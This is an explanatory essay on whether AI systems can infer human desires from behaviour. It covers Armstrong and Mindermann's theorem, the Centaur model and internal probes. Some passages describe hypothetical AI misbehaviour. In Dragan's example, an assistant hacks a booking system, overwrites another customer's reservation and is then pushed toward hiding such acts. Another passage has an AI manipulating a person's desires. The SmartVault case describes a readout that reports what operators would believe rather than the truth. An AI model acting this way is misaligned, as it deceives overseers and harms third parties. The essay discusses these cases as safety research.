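Imitation and crude error models are often good enough. Christiano accepts that they work for driving, where people are nearly rational and their errors nearly random, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. For such tasks he wants AI to make better decisions than the best human experts, so there is nobody to imitate. He also thinks writing down how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would probably be no easier than writing down a complete model of their behaviour.

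Cognitive science might not help either. Christiano thinks researchers are more likely to learn that the question of what the human brain optimises isn't well defined than to find a principled answer. If there is such an answer, his best guess is something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by a person's desires.

### Any desire fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann give the problem a mathematical form. They assume the AI already knows the person's policy $\pi$ and her environment perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her. A planner $p$, which may be any function from reward functions to policies, and a reward function $R$ with values between −1 and 1 form a planner-reward pair. The pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if

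$$p(R) = \pi$$

They prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The theorem's other half, which is true by definition, is that any planner capable of producing $\pi$ does so for at least one reward function. Perfect knowledge of what someone does therefore rules out no reward functions, only the planners that could never have produced her behaviour.

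The ambiguity is much milder when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers people who fit the maximum-entropy model exactly and whose discount factor $\gamma$ the observer knows. In that case, as Rawat and Rust write it, the reward functions that nobody can tell apart from the true $r$ are

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\,P(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

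where $h$ is any function of the situation and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. The person collects $h(s')$ on reaching a new situation and pays $h(s)$ on leaving the old one. Like loans at her own discount factor, these payments never affect which action is best. Further observation can remove most of what ambiguity remains, because Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments with sufficiently different consequences settle the reward up to a constant. More environments don't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since a different planner can always absorb whatever the person does in them.

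They measure the possible harm by the AI's regret, comparing its policy $\pi$ with the best policy for the true reward function. They take a bound from Everitt and colleagues (2017), who studied agents that receive a corrupted reward signal:

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret any policy could have. For example, suppose an AI knows that either buying a ticket or not buying it is worth 1 and the other is worth −1, but not which is which. The wrong choice earns 2 less than the right one, so the worst possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 in either case. No policy can guarantee less, because buying more often reduces the regret in one case and increases it by the same amount in the other.

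One referee of an earlier draft, whose report NeurIPS (2018) published, objected that the result was already Theorem 11 in the paper by Everitt and colleagues, with an unknown planner in place of an unknown corruption. The referee suggested emphasising simplicity instead. That seems right, since a result that assumes nothing about the planner was bound to be discouraging. Similar "no free lunch" theorems hold throughout machine learning, and researchers usually get around them by preferring simple hypotheses.

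### Five explanations of a seat belt

Suppose a man wears his seat belt on long trips but not on short ones. People who know him would say that he wants to be safe and that leaving it off is a bad habit. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three alternatives that also fit his behaviour, which they call degenerate because they don't offer a believable view of him. With an indifferent planner, he wants nothing and acts as he does anyway. With a greedy planner, he wants only to do whatever he does. With an anti-greedy planner, he hates everything he does and always picks the action he likes least.

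We can also reverse the everyday explanation by changing the sign of both the reward function and the planner's response to it. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour stays the same.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward on short trips (off / on) | Reward on long trips (off / on) | What an AI that maximises the reward would aim for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Off on short trips, on on long ones, whatever the reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Nothing in particular |
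| Greedy | Highest immediate reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Off on short trips, on on long ones |
| Anti-greedy | Lowest immediate reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | On on short trips, off on long ones |
| Everyday | Highest reward on long trips, off by habit on short ones | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Always on |
| Everyday, reversed | Lowest reward on long trips, off by habit on short ones | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 | Always off |

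All five explanations predict the man's behaviour perfectly. Yet an AI could end up aiming for any of the four possible combinations of wearing or not wearing a belt on the two kinds of trip. The explanations also disagree about how often he makes a mistake. He never does if the indifferent or greedy explanation is right, always does if the anti-greedy one is, and does only on short trips if the everyday one is.

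### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right one

The three degenerate explanations look contrived, so a preference for simple explanations ought to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A long list of even numbers, for example, is simple because a short program can print it.

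Their argument starts from the fact that anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes one short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. They then show that the degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, using six basic operations:

1. Attach the zero reward function to a planner.
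2. Attach the greedy planner to a reward function.
3. Run a planner on a reward function to get a policy.
4. Reverse the sign of both the planner and the reward function.
5. Turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it.
6. Turn a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

Operations 3, 5 and 1, in that order, turn any compatible pair into the indifferent one. Operations 3, 6 and 2 produce the greedy pair, and adding operation 4 produces the anti-greedy pair. These recipes stay the same length however complicated the person is. If the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits to describe and each recipe takes at most 200, then every degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

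Armstrong and Mindermann prove this (their Proposition 7) for any programming language that can express the recipes briefly. The claim that ordinary languages can do so is informal, but it is easy to believe because the greedy planner, for instance, needs little more than a loop that compares the available actions.

Their Proposition 8 concerns the reversed pair and has the same status. Applying Operation 4 to the everyday explanation gives its reverse, and applying it again restores the original, so the lengths of the two explanations can differ by at most the length of that operation. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes what a person wants from the exact opposite. Engineers often describe a problem as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward, and this doesn't make their programs longer. An AI that mistook a person's cost function for their desires would work to make them worse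 off.

The AI will discard the planner and maximise the reward function alone, so it matters which of two equally accurate planner-reward pairs it has chosen. Most sciences can ignore such duplicates. A physicist who swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" on every electric charge would have a theory that makes the same predictions, and she wanted the theory for its predictions.

Even a small difference in complexity can matter, though. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, one that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. So these propositions don't prove that the everyday explanation is less likely than its rivals. The referee similarly objected that being among the simplest pairs means little if the allowed constant is large. Still, if the everyday explanation were only a few bits simpler than its reverse, that would probably reflect how the language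 handles minus signs more than anything about the man.

### Is the everyday explanation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity favours the wrong answer also requires the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgements of rationality, to be clearly more complex than the degenerate pairs. They state this as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments.

Their first argument is that biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, a bias psychologists call anchoring. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is in each case, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

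This isn't convincing on its own, because the policy is just as intricate. A complete table of what someone would pay for chocolate after thinking of a high number already includes how strongly the number affects the price. The shortest program that generates the table might even work by combining a fondness for chocolate with a tendency to anchor. In that case the reasonable pair would be the simplest way to produce the behaviour, and each degenerate pair would be slightly longer because it contained the reasonable one. The theorem and the two propositions don't rule this out.

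Their better argument is that a reasonable pair contains information the policy lacks about which choices are mistakes. The man's policy is "off" on short trips and "on" on long ones. The everyday explanation adds that "off" is a mistake. A program that generates both the behaviour and these judgements has to be longer than one that generates only the behaviour, unless some short rule derives the judgements from the behaviour.

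Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that there is such a rule, partly because people disagree about the verdicts. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Another used the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rationality. People disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Verdicts therefore depend partly on who makes them, and that information can't come from the policy of the person being judged.

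They add that thousands of years of searching have not produced a simple theory of human rationality, though they say this is no proof. It is rather weak evidence, since physicists haven't found all the laws of nature either, and few of them conclude that the laws are complex.

To make this step rigorous, the earlier draft assumed that the verdicts are complex even for someone who already knows the policy. The NeurIPS referee called this a strong and unjustified assumption, but then found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The step remains unproved, though. If the conjecture is false, the everyday explanation may well be the simplest, but its reverse will still be nearly as simple.

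### Other ways of measuring simplicity

The result depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a language could be designed in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair needs an enormously long description. Changing the language can change a pair's complexity by an arbitrarily large constant, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But designing such a language would require already knowing the reasonable pair, so the language couldn't help anyone find it.

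Perhaps the measure should also include computation time. To choose an action, the greedy planner must compute the reward for each option, which means running the man's whole policy each time to check whether he would do it. A measure that penalises slow programs seems to count against the greedy pair. It doesn't count against the indifferent pair, which ignores the reward function and runs the policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a way for the greedy pair to avoid this penalty. If planners may read a reward function's source code, the greedy planner can detect that the code merely wraps a policy and run that policy directly.

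Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner doesn't help, because zero is the simplest reward function and the greedy planner is about as simple as planners get. Some people have suggested requiring the two to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them. For example, the man's planner could be indifferent on short trips and greedy on long ones, with a reward of 1 for wearing the belt on long trips and 0 for everything else. The everyday explanation has the same planner, but in it he also wants to be safe on short trips. His behaviour can't show whether he does, because the reward doesn't affect the planner on those trips.

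Rohin Shah, who introduced a republished post by Armstrong on the same result, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. The proof doesn't clearly extend to every machine learning technique for favouring simple models, but he takes it as a sign that those techniques would fail too.

### But people do this every day

A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that people infer each other's desires all the time and are often right. Trade and friendship would hardly be possible otherwise. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to humans as well. If people reach similar conclusions about each other, they must share normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and which they didn't learn from observation. This explains how everyday inference can succeed, but it also means that agreement between people isn't independent evidence that they are right, since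 they may agree because they start from the same assumptions.

The same applies to what people say about themselves. The man may admit that he ought to wear his belt on short trips. The complete table includes this admission, so the indifferent planner produces it too, and the greedy explanation gives him a reward of 1 for making it.

Another commenter thought a few obvious constraints would be enough. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he argued that this justified discarding any explanation on which he wanted to be stabbed or didn't care. Armstrong answered that rejecting a particular reward function is easy, but a great many wrong ones are simpler than the right one. Anyone who added enough information to exclude them all, he said, would in effect have written the right one by hand. The commenter replied that each such constraint removes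 a large group of reward functions at once.

They are both partly right, as the seat belt example shows. Requiring that the man prefers to wear his belt on long trips rules out the indifferent, anti-greedy and reversed explanations. It leaves the everyday explanation and the greedy one, on which he really does prefer to leave the belt off on short trips. Obvious constraints can therefore remove the absurd explanations, but the constraints needed to settle whether he is making a mistake are not obvious.

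*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still treats the theorem as a basic limit on inferring rewards from behaviour, unless one assumes a correct account of how people turn desires into actions. It also mentions researchers who estimated drivers' skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. That assumption is safe on a road, but it supplies part of what the AI was supposed to infer.

### Looking inside

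Knowing how a person reaches her decisions might settle what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet instead of folding. Her cards beat everything except one unlikely hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. If Alice wants money, she has judged from her cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These desires are opposites, but calling is rational in both cases, given what she believes.

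If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if we were confident that a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represented that probability. For a human Alice, we would have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain.

Sometimes even an agent's complete program isn't enough to determine what it wants. Armstrong's post describes an agent whose whole program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The switch could be like coercive brain surgery, which stops the agent from doing what it wants. It could instead free the agent from a social obligation to press the first button, or change which button gives it pleasure.

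These readings matter if the AI can operate the switch. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that a man's desires would stay the same if it manipulated him, and thinks there is a 1% chance that he would truly want whatever it made him pursue. If left alone, he would get a value of 0.4. Suppose the AI could make him pursue something worth 1 to him if he truly wants it and 0.395 if he doesn't. The expected value of manipulating him is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.395, or about 0.401, so the AI does it. Armstrong and Mindermann think such opportunities are very plausible. They add that when a person is less than fully rational, an AI that maximised his reward would gain by overriding his choices even if it knew his desires exactly, because their formalism has no term for self-determination.

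### Situations nobody has observed

Christiano's table covers every situation, but a real predictor learns from a limited number of them. Suppose the kiosk starts selling tickets that reveal the result immediately. The woman will stop buying if she was paying for an evening of daydreaming, but she will keep buying if she overrates the odds. Her past purchases are the same in both cases, so a model that has predicted all of them may still be wrong about the next one.

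Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far past behaviour determines future behaviour. They write about AI systems, but their mathematics covers any agent that meets their assumptions. They generously assume that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer can see that utility, and that the agent has correct beliefs about the consequences of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it. Armstrong and Mindermann ask about unknown desires when behaviour is known everywhere, whereas Bellot, Richens and Everitt take the desire as known and ask what the agent will do in a new environment.

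In the main example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In the population it knows, A helps 60% of patients and B helps 40%, so it prescribes A. Among the 40% of these patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, A helps everyone and B helps half. The AI then moves to a population in which every patient takes a second drug that holds blood pressure at that level.

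The observations don't show how the other 60% would respond with their blood pressure at that level. Depending on what the AI believes about them, it could expect A to help anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new population, and B anywhere from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the observations. In one, A helps 80% and B 20%. In the other, A helps 40% and B 80%. The AI will prescribe A if it has learned the first model and B if it has learned the second, and its past prescriptions can't show which.

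Past behaviour narrows the possibilities. If the most the AI could expect from one treatment is less than the least it could expect from the other, an observer can rule out the first. If 90% of the known population had already had the relevant blood pressure, the range of what the AI could expect from each treatment would be only 10 percentage points wide, and the two ranges would overlap less often. Watching the AI in several environments can narrow them further. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out either treatment.

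Inferring human desires is most like the case in which the observer can't see the agent's real utility. Suppose the AI has its own notion of health, different from the medical test others use to judge its results. Judged by the AI's notion, the advantage of A over B could in principle be anywhere from −1 to 1. If the observer can see the utility, past behaviour raises the lower limit to −0.4. If the observer can't see it and knows nothing about how the AI's notion relates to the test, the limit stays at −1. It rises to −0.64 if the observer may assume that the AI's notion agrees with at least 90% of the test's good results. The observer has to get that 90% figure from something other than the AI's behaviour.

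## Do today's large predictors of human behaviour contain desires that can be read out?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour doesn't determine a desire, but a network trained only to predict behaviour might still build something that works like one, because it makes prediction easier. In *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts on an AI alignment forum, John Maxwell gives the example of a hockey match in which the teams change ends for the second period. A model that keeps what each team wants separate from how it plays only has to swap which net each team is aiming for, while a model that has learned which way each player skates must learn everything again. Maxwell adds that if people find an abstraction useful, an AI probably will too, and the idea that people have preferences helps predict how they change their plans when they learn something new.

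Armstrong, whom he was answering, doubted that a model is simplest when it separates preferences from everything else. People find that separation easy because they have a theory of mind, a working understanding of what others think and want. A system that doesn't share this theory of mind might find a different division simpler. Armstrong allowed that it might not, and thought the question worth investigating empirically.

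Hockey is a favourable case for reading out desires, because the rules reverse the players' aim at a known moment without changing their habits. There is much less reason for a predictor to represent the ticket buyer's desire separately, because it can predict the effect of the lesson about the odds without representing what the lesson changed.

### The narrow zone

Steiner thinks that more training for prediction would make matters worse. He argues that human values appear only in "a narrow zone of abstraction", above biology and below population statistics. Training that scores an AI on prediction alone pushes it towards a lower level, because a finer description usually predicts better. If we describe the ticket buyer in terms of wanting and overrating, we can predict that she buys on 60% of days. A complete description of her nerve cells might let us predict which days, without mentioning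 wanting.

Steiner also considers a shortcut in which an AI learns from sensory data and human writing together, so that it links words to the things they describe. Its designers could then pick out what someone wants by naming it. He expects this to fail if the AI has enough resources, because it would come to divide the world up differently from people, and the words would no longer pick out concepts that extend to new situations as ours do.

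A commenter objected that his own values were not cut off from biology, since he wanted his body to stay healthy. He would welcome an AI that understood the level below his values and could express them in terms of that level. Steiner replied that "healthy" is a high-level description, because it doesn't specify what any organ should be doing. At present it makes little difference whether an AI protects someone's health or the state of their organs. With better technology, a person who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while a person who wants to keep their organs as they are would object.

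The commenter had a better argument, based on brains. Each brain develops its own way of encoding concepts, yet a traveller who makes an honest effort can learn fairly well what people in a foreign country want. If a difference in encoding ruled out learning someone's values, people couldn't learn each other's either. Steiner accepted part of this, but pointed out that people who agree about everyday cases end up far apart when they consider utopias or artificial moral dilemmas. Steiner also argued that the traveller succeeds by learning which concepts the locals use, and would do a lot worse after watching a snippet of their behaviour without talking to them. Steiner thought many value learning schemes left the AI in that position.

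Large language models have weakened that last point, because they learn from far more conversation than any traveller has. But they may still not extend the concepts as people would, and most of the rest of the exchange was about this. The commenter argued that generalisation is a central problem throughout machine learning, so anyone who builds a very capable AI will have to solve it anyway. The commenter also argued that the AI doesn't need to generalise perfectly. It could find every reasonable way to extend what people have told it, then ask them about cases where these extensions disagree until few possibilities remained.

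Steiner answered that "generalising well" covers several tasks, and progress on one needn't bring progress on the others. In the ticket buyer's case, an AI might have to predict next month's purchases at the same kiosk, predict what she does when the kiosk introduces instant tickets, or decide whether to buy tickets for her. Only the last task requires the AI to do better than the person it learned from, because her past choices are flawed examples of the right answer. Steiner noted that systems which manage this usually rely on a handwritten model of the person. He also distrusted the questions the AI would ask, because the cases it is most uncertain about may well be ones that people find hard, and it would then treat their least reliable answers as its most informative evidence.

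Asking therefore helps most where the person can see what is at stake. Asking her could show whether she likes instant tickets, but it would do much less to settle whether she should want them. An AI that only said what she would say could never tell her she had the odds wrong.

### When would a predictor leave the zone?

In an exchange with Maxwell, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the best possible predictor would update its probabilities over low-level physics. It would contain all the information about human values, exactly as a physical human does, but no single neuron would activate when somebody got what they wanted.

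Wentworth concedes that no existing system is anywhere near this limit. Today's networks have far too little computing power to model people at the level of physics, so they have to use some abstraction, and he thinks "human values" would probably be a natural one under a wide range of conditions. He worries that nobody has a good way to tell when a network has left that range, so relying on it to stay there would be a gamble.

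There may not be one natural abstraction to find. Maxwell rejects the strong form of the hypothesis that different minds arrive at the same abstractions, because languages, cultures and even researchers in one field divide the world up differently. That counts somewhat against his hockey argument. *contra steiner on too many natural abstractions* suggests that having many abstractions of human values need not be a serious obstacle. It defines "ideal values" as those we would be happy for powerful systems to optimise if we were fully informed. It then offers a guess that the abstraction an AI is likely to use is something like the minimal latents of those values, which are roughly the smallest set of hidden variables that accounts for them. Even if the guess is right, somebody has to decide what we would be happy with if fully informed, and predicting behaviour doesn't require deciding that.

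The narrow-zone argument is therefore a reason to expect trouble from extremely powerful predictors, but it doesn't show that existing ones lack a usable concept of desire. For existing predictors, it makes more sense to look at what they can do and what researchers have found inside them.

### Centaur

Psychologists used to write a separate model for each kind of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, built a single model to predict people's behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on a huge body of text, and trained it further on Psych-101, their dataset of 160 experiments transcribed into ordinary language. In these experiments, 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices.

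For the additional training, Binz and colleagues left Llama's parameters unchanged and added adapters, small sets of trainable parameters amounting to 0.15% of the original number. They scored the model only on the words that recorded a participant's response, so it learned to predict people's responses rather than the text of the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

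For the main test, they trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and predicted the responses of the remaining 10%. They measured the fit by negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each response a person made, averaged over all responses, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a collection of specialised cognitive models 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that had such a model.

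The table gives $e$ raised to minus each score, which is a typical probability (a geometric mean). The tests used experiments that were not in the training data.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The number of options, three in place of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
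| The whole subject, logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None |

(The rows aren't comparable with each other, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible responses.)

The gap between 64% and 57% compounds with each choice. Over 100 choices, a difference of 0.12 per choice makes what people did about 160,000 times more probable under Centaur than under the specialised models. The test with three options is a little less demanding than it sounds, because the training data already included similar tasks with more than three.

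Centaur also predicted response times, which it had not been trained on. People tend to respond more slowly when a choice is more uncertain, so Binz and colleagues used the spread of each model's predicted probabilities to predict nearly four million response times. Centaur's spread accounted for 58% of the variation, compared with 40% for Llama's and 38% for the specialised models'.

Predicting a person's next choice from their real earlier choices is easier than producing a whole run of behaviour, because the real choices keep correcting the model. The researchers therefore also fed Centaur its own responses and compared the resulting runs with those of human participants. One of the tasks was the two-step task, in which the participant picks a spaceship that usually flies to a particular planet, then looks for treasure where it lands. If a ship makes an unusual trip to the other planet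 and the participant finds treasure, someone who repeats rewarded choices will pick the same ship again, while someone who plans ahead will switch to the ship that usually goes to that planet. People use either strategy or a mixture, and Centaur's simulated runs showed the same variety.

For value learning, Centaur's success here is in modelling how people choose rather than what they want. The repeater and the planner both want treasure because the experimenter has told them to look for it. Switching from spaceships to magic carpets changes the story but not that aim, and adding a third option to a task about collecting rewards doesn't change the aim either. So these tests show that Centaur can apply a way of choosing in new surroundings, as in Maxwell's hockey match. They don't show that it represents the aim separately, because the aim hardly varied. A more informative test would keep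 the ships, planets and treasure the same and give participants different reasons to want the treasure.

Another result shows why a model that predicts people well may not advise them well. In an earlier study, people were good at predicting other people's moves in four economic games, but bad at predicting those of an artificial agent whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur showed the same pattern, predicting people correctly 64% of the time and the agent 35% of the time. A model of human beings should share this weakness, but it would be a fault in an adviser.

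*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to treating Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how the whole mind works. It says the proposal rests on taking replicated behaviour as a sign of some underlying agreement with the mechanisms of human thought. That inference is weak for desires, because several explanations can predict the same behaviour equally well, like the five for the man's seat belt. Any evidence that Centaur contains the right explanation has to come from examining the model's internals.

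### Reading a network's activity

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur's internal activity with human brain activity. They used brain scans from an earlier study in which 94 people each made 300 choices in the two-step task. They recorded Centaur's internal activity before each choice and after each result, then used regression to predict the activity of each brain region from these recordings, separately for each participant. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although Centaur's training had included no brain data. The variables of a conventional cognitive model predicted the scans substantially worse than either.

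This is good evidence that training on choices moved Centaur's internal activity closer to whatever varies in people's brains during the task. But that can include what the participant sees, whether she has just found treasure, and which ship she is about to pick. A network could represent all of these, and so predict the scans well, without representing what she wants. The comparison also covers a whole brain region at a time, so it doesn't identify any part of Centaur's activity as the desire.

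A more direct method is to train a probe, a small model that estimates one quantity from a network's internal activity. Suppose researchers collect descriptions of many ticket buyers, label each by how much the person wants the money, and train a probe that recovers the label from the network's activity. They have then decoded the desire in the sense that the activity contains information about it, but the network may not use that information. For example, a description that mentions unpaid bills affects the activity of any network that processes it, even one that predicts purchases entirely from how often the person has bought before.

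To find out whether the network uses the quantity, researchers have to change it and watch the predictions. The ticket-buyer model with a belief step shows how they should change. Raising the buyer's desire by 1 lifts her purchase rate from 60% to 80% before the lesson about the odds, and from 27% to 50% after it. Raising her overestimate of the odds by 1 would have the same effect, so to tell the two apart, researchers also need the network's predictions of her answers to a quiz about the odds, which should change with the belief but not with the desire.

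Even this test assumes that wanting the money doesn't make her more hopeful about winning it. If it does, the desire will affect the quiz answers too. A network that passed would have an internal variable with the right role in producing behaviour, which is more than a label. But that variable might correspond to a craving she would rather not have.

Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has described how a language model could come to have such a variable. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), she suggests that training a network to predict the next word might teach it to infer a person's goal from what has happened so far, plan towards that goal using an internal model of the world, and predict the first step of the plan. The predictor would then contain something close to a planner and a reward function. Another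 possibility she mentions is that the network learns a less tidy collection of rules of thumb that happens to generalise well.

Dragan knew of early research that used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into components that are easier to interpret. The researchers thought they had found signs of temporal difference learning, in which a system revises its estimate of future reward at every step. That would be evidence that a network estimates how well things are going relative to some reward, but not that the reward is what a particular person wants.

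She sees this possibility mainly as a danger. If a network already has a general ability to plan towards goals, later training need only redirect that ability towards a goal that produces behaviour that looks good during training. The structure that would make a desire readable would then also let a slightly wrong goal produce competent and harmful behaviour in new situations.

### Dragan's house of cards

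About ten years before the talk, Dragan worried that a robot told to clean up a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards, because the robot had no way to infer that people cared about the cards. She no longer worries about that. If someone asks Gemini, Google's language model, whether "clean up" includes the house of cards, the model can infer that the owner probably wants to keep it.

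She now worries that developers have no way to extract what a model has learned about people's wishes and make it the training target. They instead fit a separate reward model to human feedback, which can be wrong. In one of her examples, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and approves. A language model asked about the episode might well predict that the user would object if he knew how he got the table, but the reward model learns from his approval.

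Dragan thinks this combination encourages deception. A system that can predict that people would disapprove of what it is doing is more likely to achieve its goal if it hides it from them. A system that sincerely mistook its goal for what people wanted would have no reason to hide anything, and people could correct it. On this argument, a better understanding of people makes a system more dangerous if that understanding doesn't shape its goal.

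One proposal is to ask the model what people want and train on the answer. Dragan calls this direction promising but shows how it can fail. In the example, the model was told to suppose that really improving everyone's life would be hard and costly, and was asked whether it would instead do something that made people think they were happy. When the prompt asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation, the model answered no and explained that the happiness would be fake. When the prompt asked only for a yes or no, it answered yes. Writing the explanation can't have changed the answer, because the yes or no came first in both cases.

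This is one example from 2024, and a newer model might well answer consistently. The inconsistency could mean that the tested model has a stable representation of what people want, which the second wording failed to reach. Developers would then need a better readout. It could also mean that the model has several tendencies to produce answers, with no single representation behind them to read out. Dragan leans towards the first explanation. "Internally, somewhere it knows," she told a questioner, though in the same answer she said she had no idea what models do and don't know about human values.

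Her evidence that models know is largely that they give sensible answers to questions like the one about the house of cards. If sensible answers are evidence of knowledge, contradictory answers must be some evidence against it. An intervention like the one described for the ticket buyer could help decide, by showing whether the same internal variable influences the answers under both wordings.

A change in training might also reduce the harm done by a poor readout. Dragan recommends that a system remain uncertain about the reward function instead of settling on one estimate. If the feedback showed that people like a little persuasion but never covered a lot of it, the system should not be confident that more is better. But she points out that this approach doesn't help when feedback is consistently wrong in one direction, because the system will then become confident of the wrong thing.

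### What is so and what people would say

Even if a later model gives the same answer however the question is worded, the readout could be consistently measuring the wrong thing. Maxwell and Wentworth discuss a simple version of this problem, in which a network learns to recognise koalas from photographs that people have labelled. The network could learn the concept of a koala, or it could learn to predict the process by which a photograph gets the label "koala". Maxwell observes that networks of both kinds score equally well in training if they classify every photograph correctly.

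The two networks stop scoring equally when the labellers make mistakes. Suppose that people label 1,000 photographs and get 30 wrong in a consistent way, perhaps by mistaking blurred wombats for koalas. A network that has learned what a koala is will match 970 labels, while one that has learned what the labellers do can match all 1,000. Training on accuracy selects the second. If the designers remove the 30 bad labels, the two networks tie at 970, and nothing in the data favours the one the designers want.

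The general problem is getting a network to report things it has learned that its operators can't observe. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, calls this "eliciting latent knowledge". In one imagined case, an AI controls a vault called SmartVault, and a thief might rob it while tampering with the sensors so that everything looks normal to the operators. The operators train a readout on questions they can answer themselves. This could produce a readout that reports what the network has learned about the vault, or a "human simulator" that reports what a person looking at the sensors would believe. The two give the same answers whenever the operators know the truth, but different ones when the thief has fooled them, which is when they need the readout.

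Maxwell proposed asking the network to predict sensors that nobody has installed, such as a hidden camera inside the vault that would show the theft even if the real cameras didn't. Christiano replied that the operators would still need training data for such sensors. If they estimate what the sensors would show, or build a few unusual ones, the network may learn to predict the result of that procedure rather than what an ideal sensor would show. Asking about an ideal sensor therefore has the same problem as asking what is really going on.

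Keeping information about what people can observe out of the network might help, since it would then have to allow for the possibility that people know everything. Christiano doubted that anyone could do this to an intelligent model without damaging it. It is hard to see how a network could contain a lot of information about human civilisation without including the fact that someone can build a microphone. He was more sympathetic to training many models and raising the alarm if any of them reports a problem, but this works only if none of them has been trained to produce frightening reports or to differ from the others for the sake of it.

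Labels are harder to choose when they describe a person's desires instead of the vault. Maxwell suggested that an AI could aim for what a particular moral philosopher, or a committee of them, would endorse. Wentworth answered that a network trained to predict the committee will learn what the committee says, which is only a proxy for human values. David Xu, another participant, added that people don't use the phrase "human values" consistently enough in writing to identify one fixed concept. So even if a language model represents what people want, its training on text may never have connected that representation to the phrase "human values".

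A readout of the ticket buyer's desire would be trained on her own account or on other people's judgements of her. If she overrates the odds and says she wants the tickets, a human simulator will report that she wants them, which is also what an accurate readout would report for someone who truly enjoys the daydream. Somebody can eventually open the vault and look inside, but the nearest equivalent for the ticket buyer is to teach her the odds, which may itself change the desire.

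## Can beliefs and biases be modelled without losing the desires?

A designer who can't find a desire inside a trained predictor can write one into the model by hand, along with named steps for belief, impatience or other sources of error. As the kiosk example showed, an extra step leaves the desire undetermined unless a new kind of data or an assumption fixes it. The extra step may also improve the model's fit to behaviour without improving the inferred desires.

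### Giving in to a donut

Evans and his co-authors built a model that allows for both false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its full value, where $k$ measures impatience. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. Someone who discounts like this may take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, yet prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, he changes his mind. A person with a constant discount factor never does, because an extra day's wait always costs the same fraction.

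In one example, Alice walks through a small grid of streets to find something to eat. She follows the shortest route to a Vegetarian Cafe, but turns off into a donut shop on the way. Another branch was closer to where she started. So her route doesn't fit someone who wanted donuts all along, or someone who wanted the cafe and kept to her plan.

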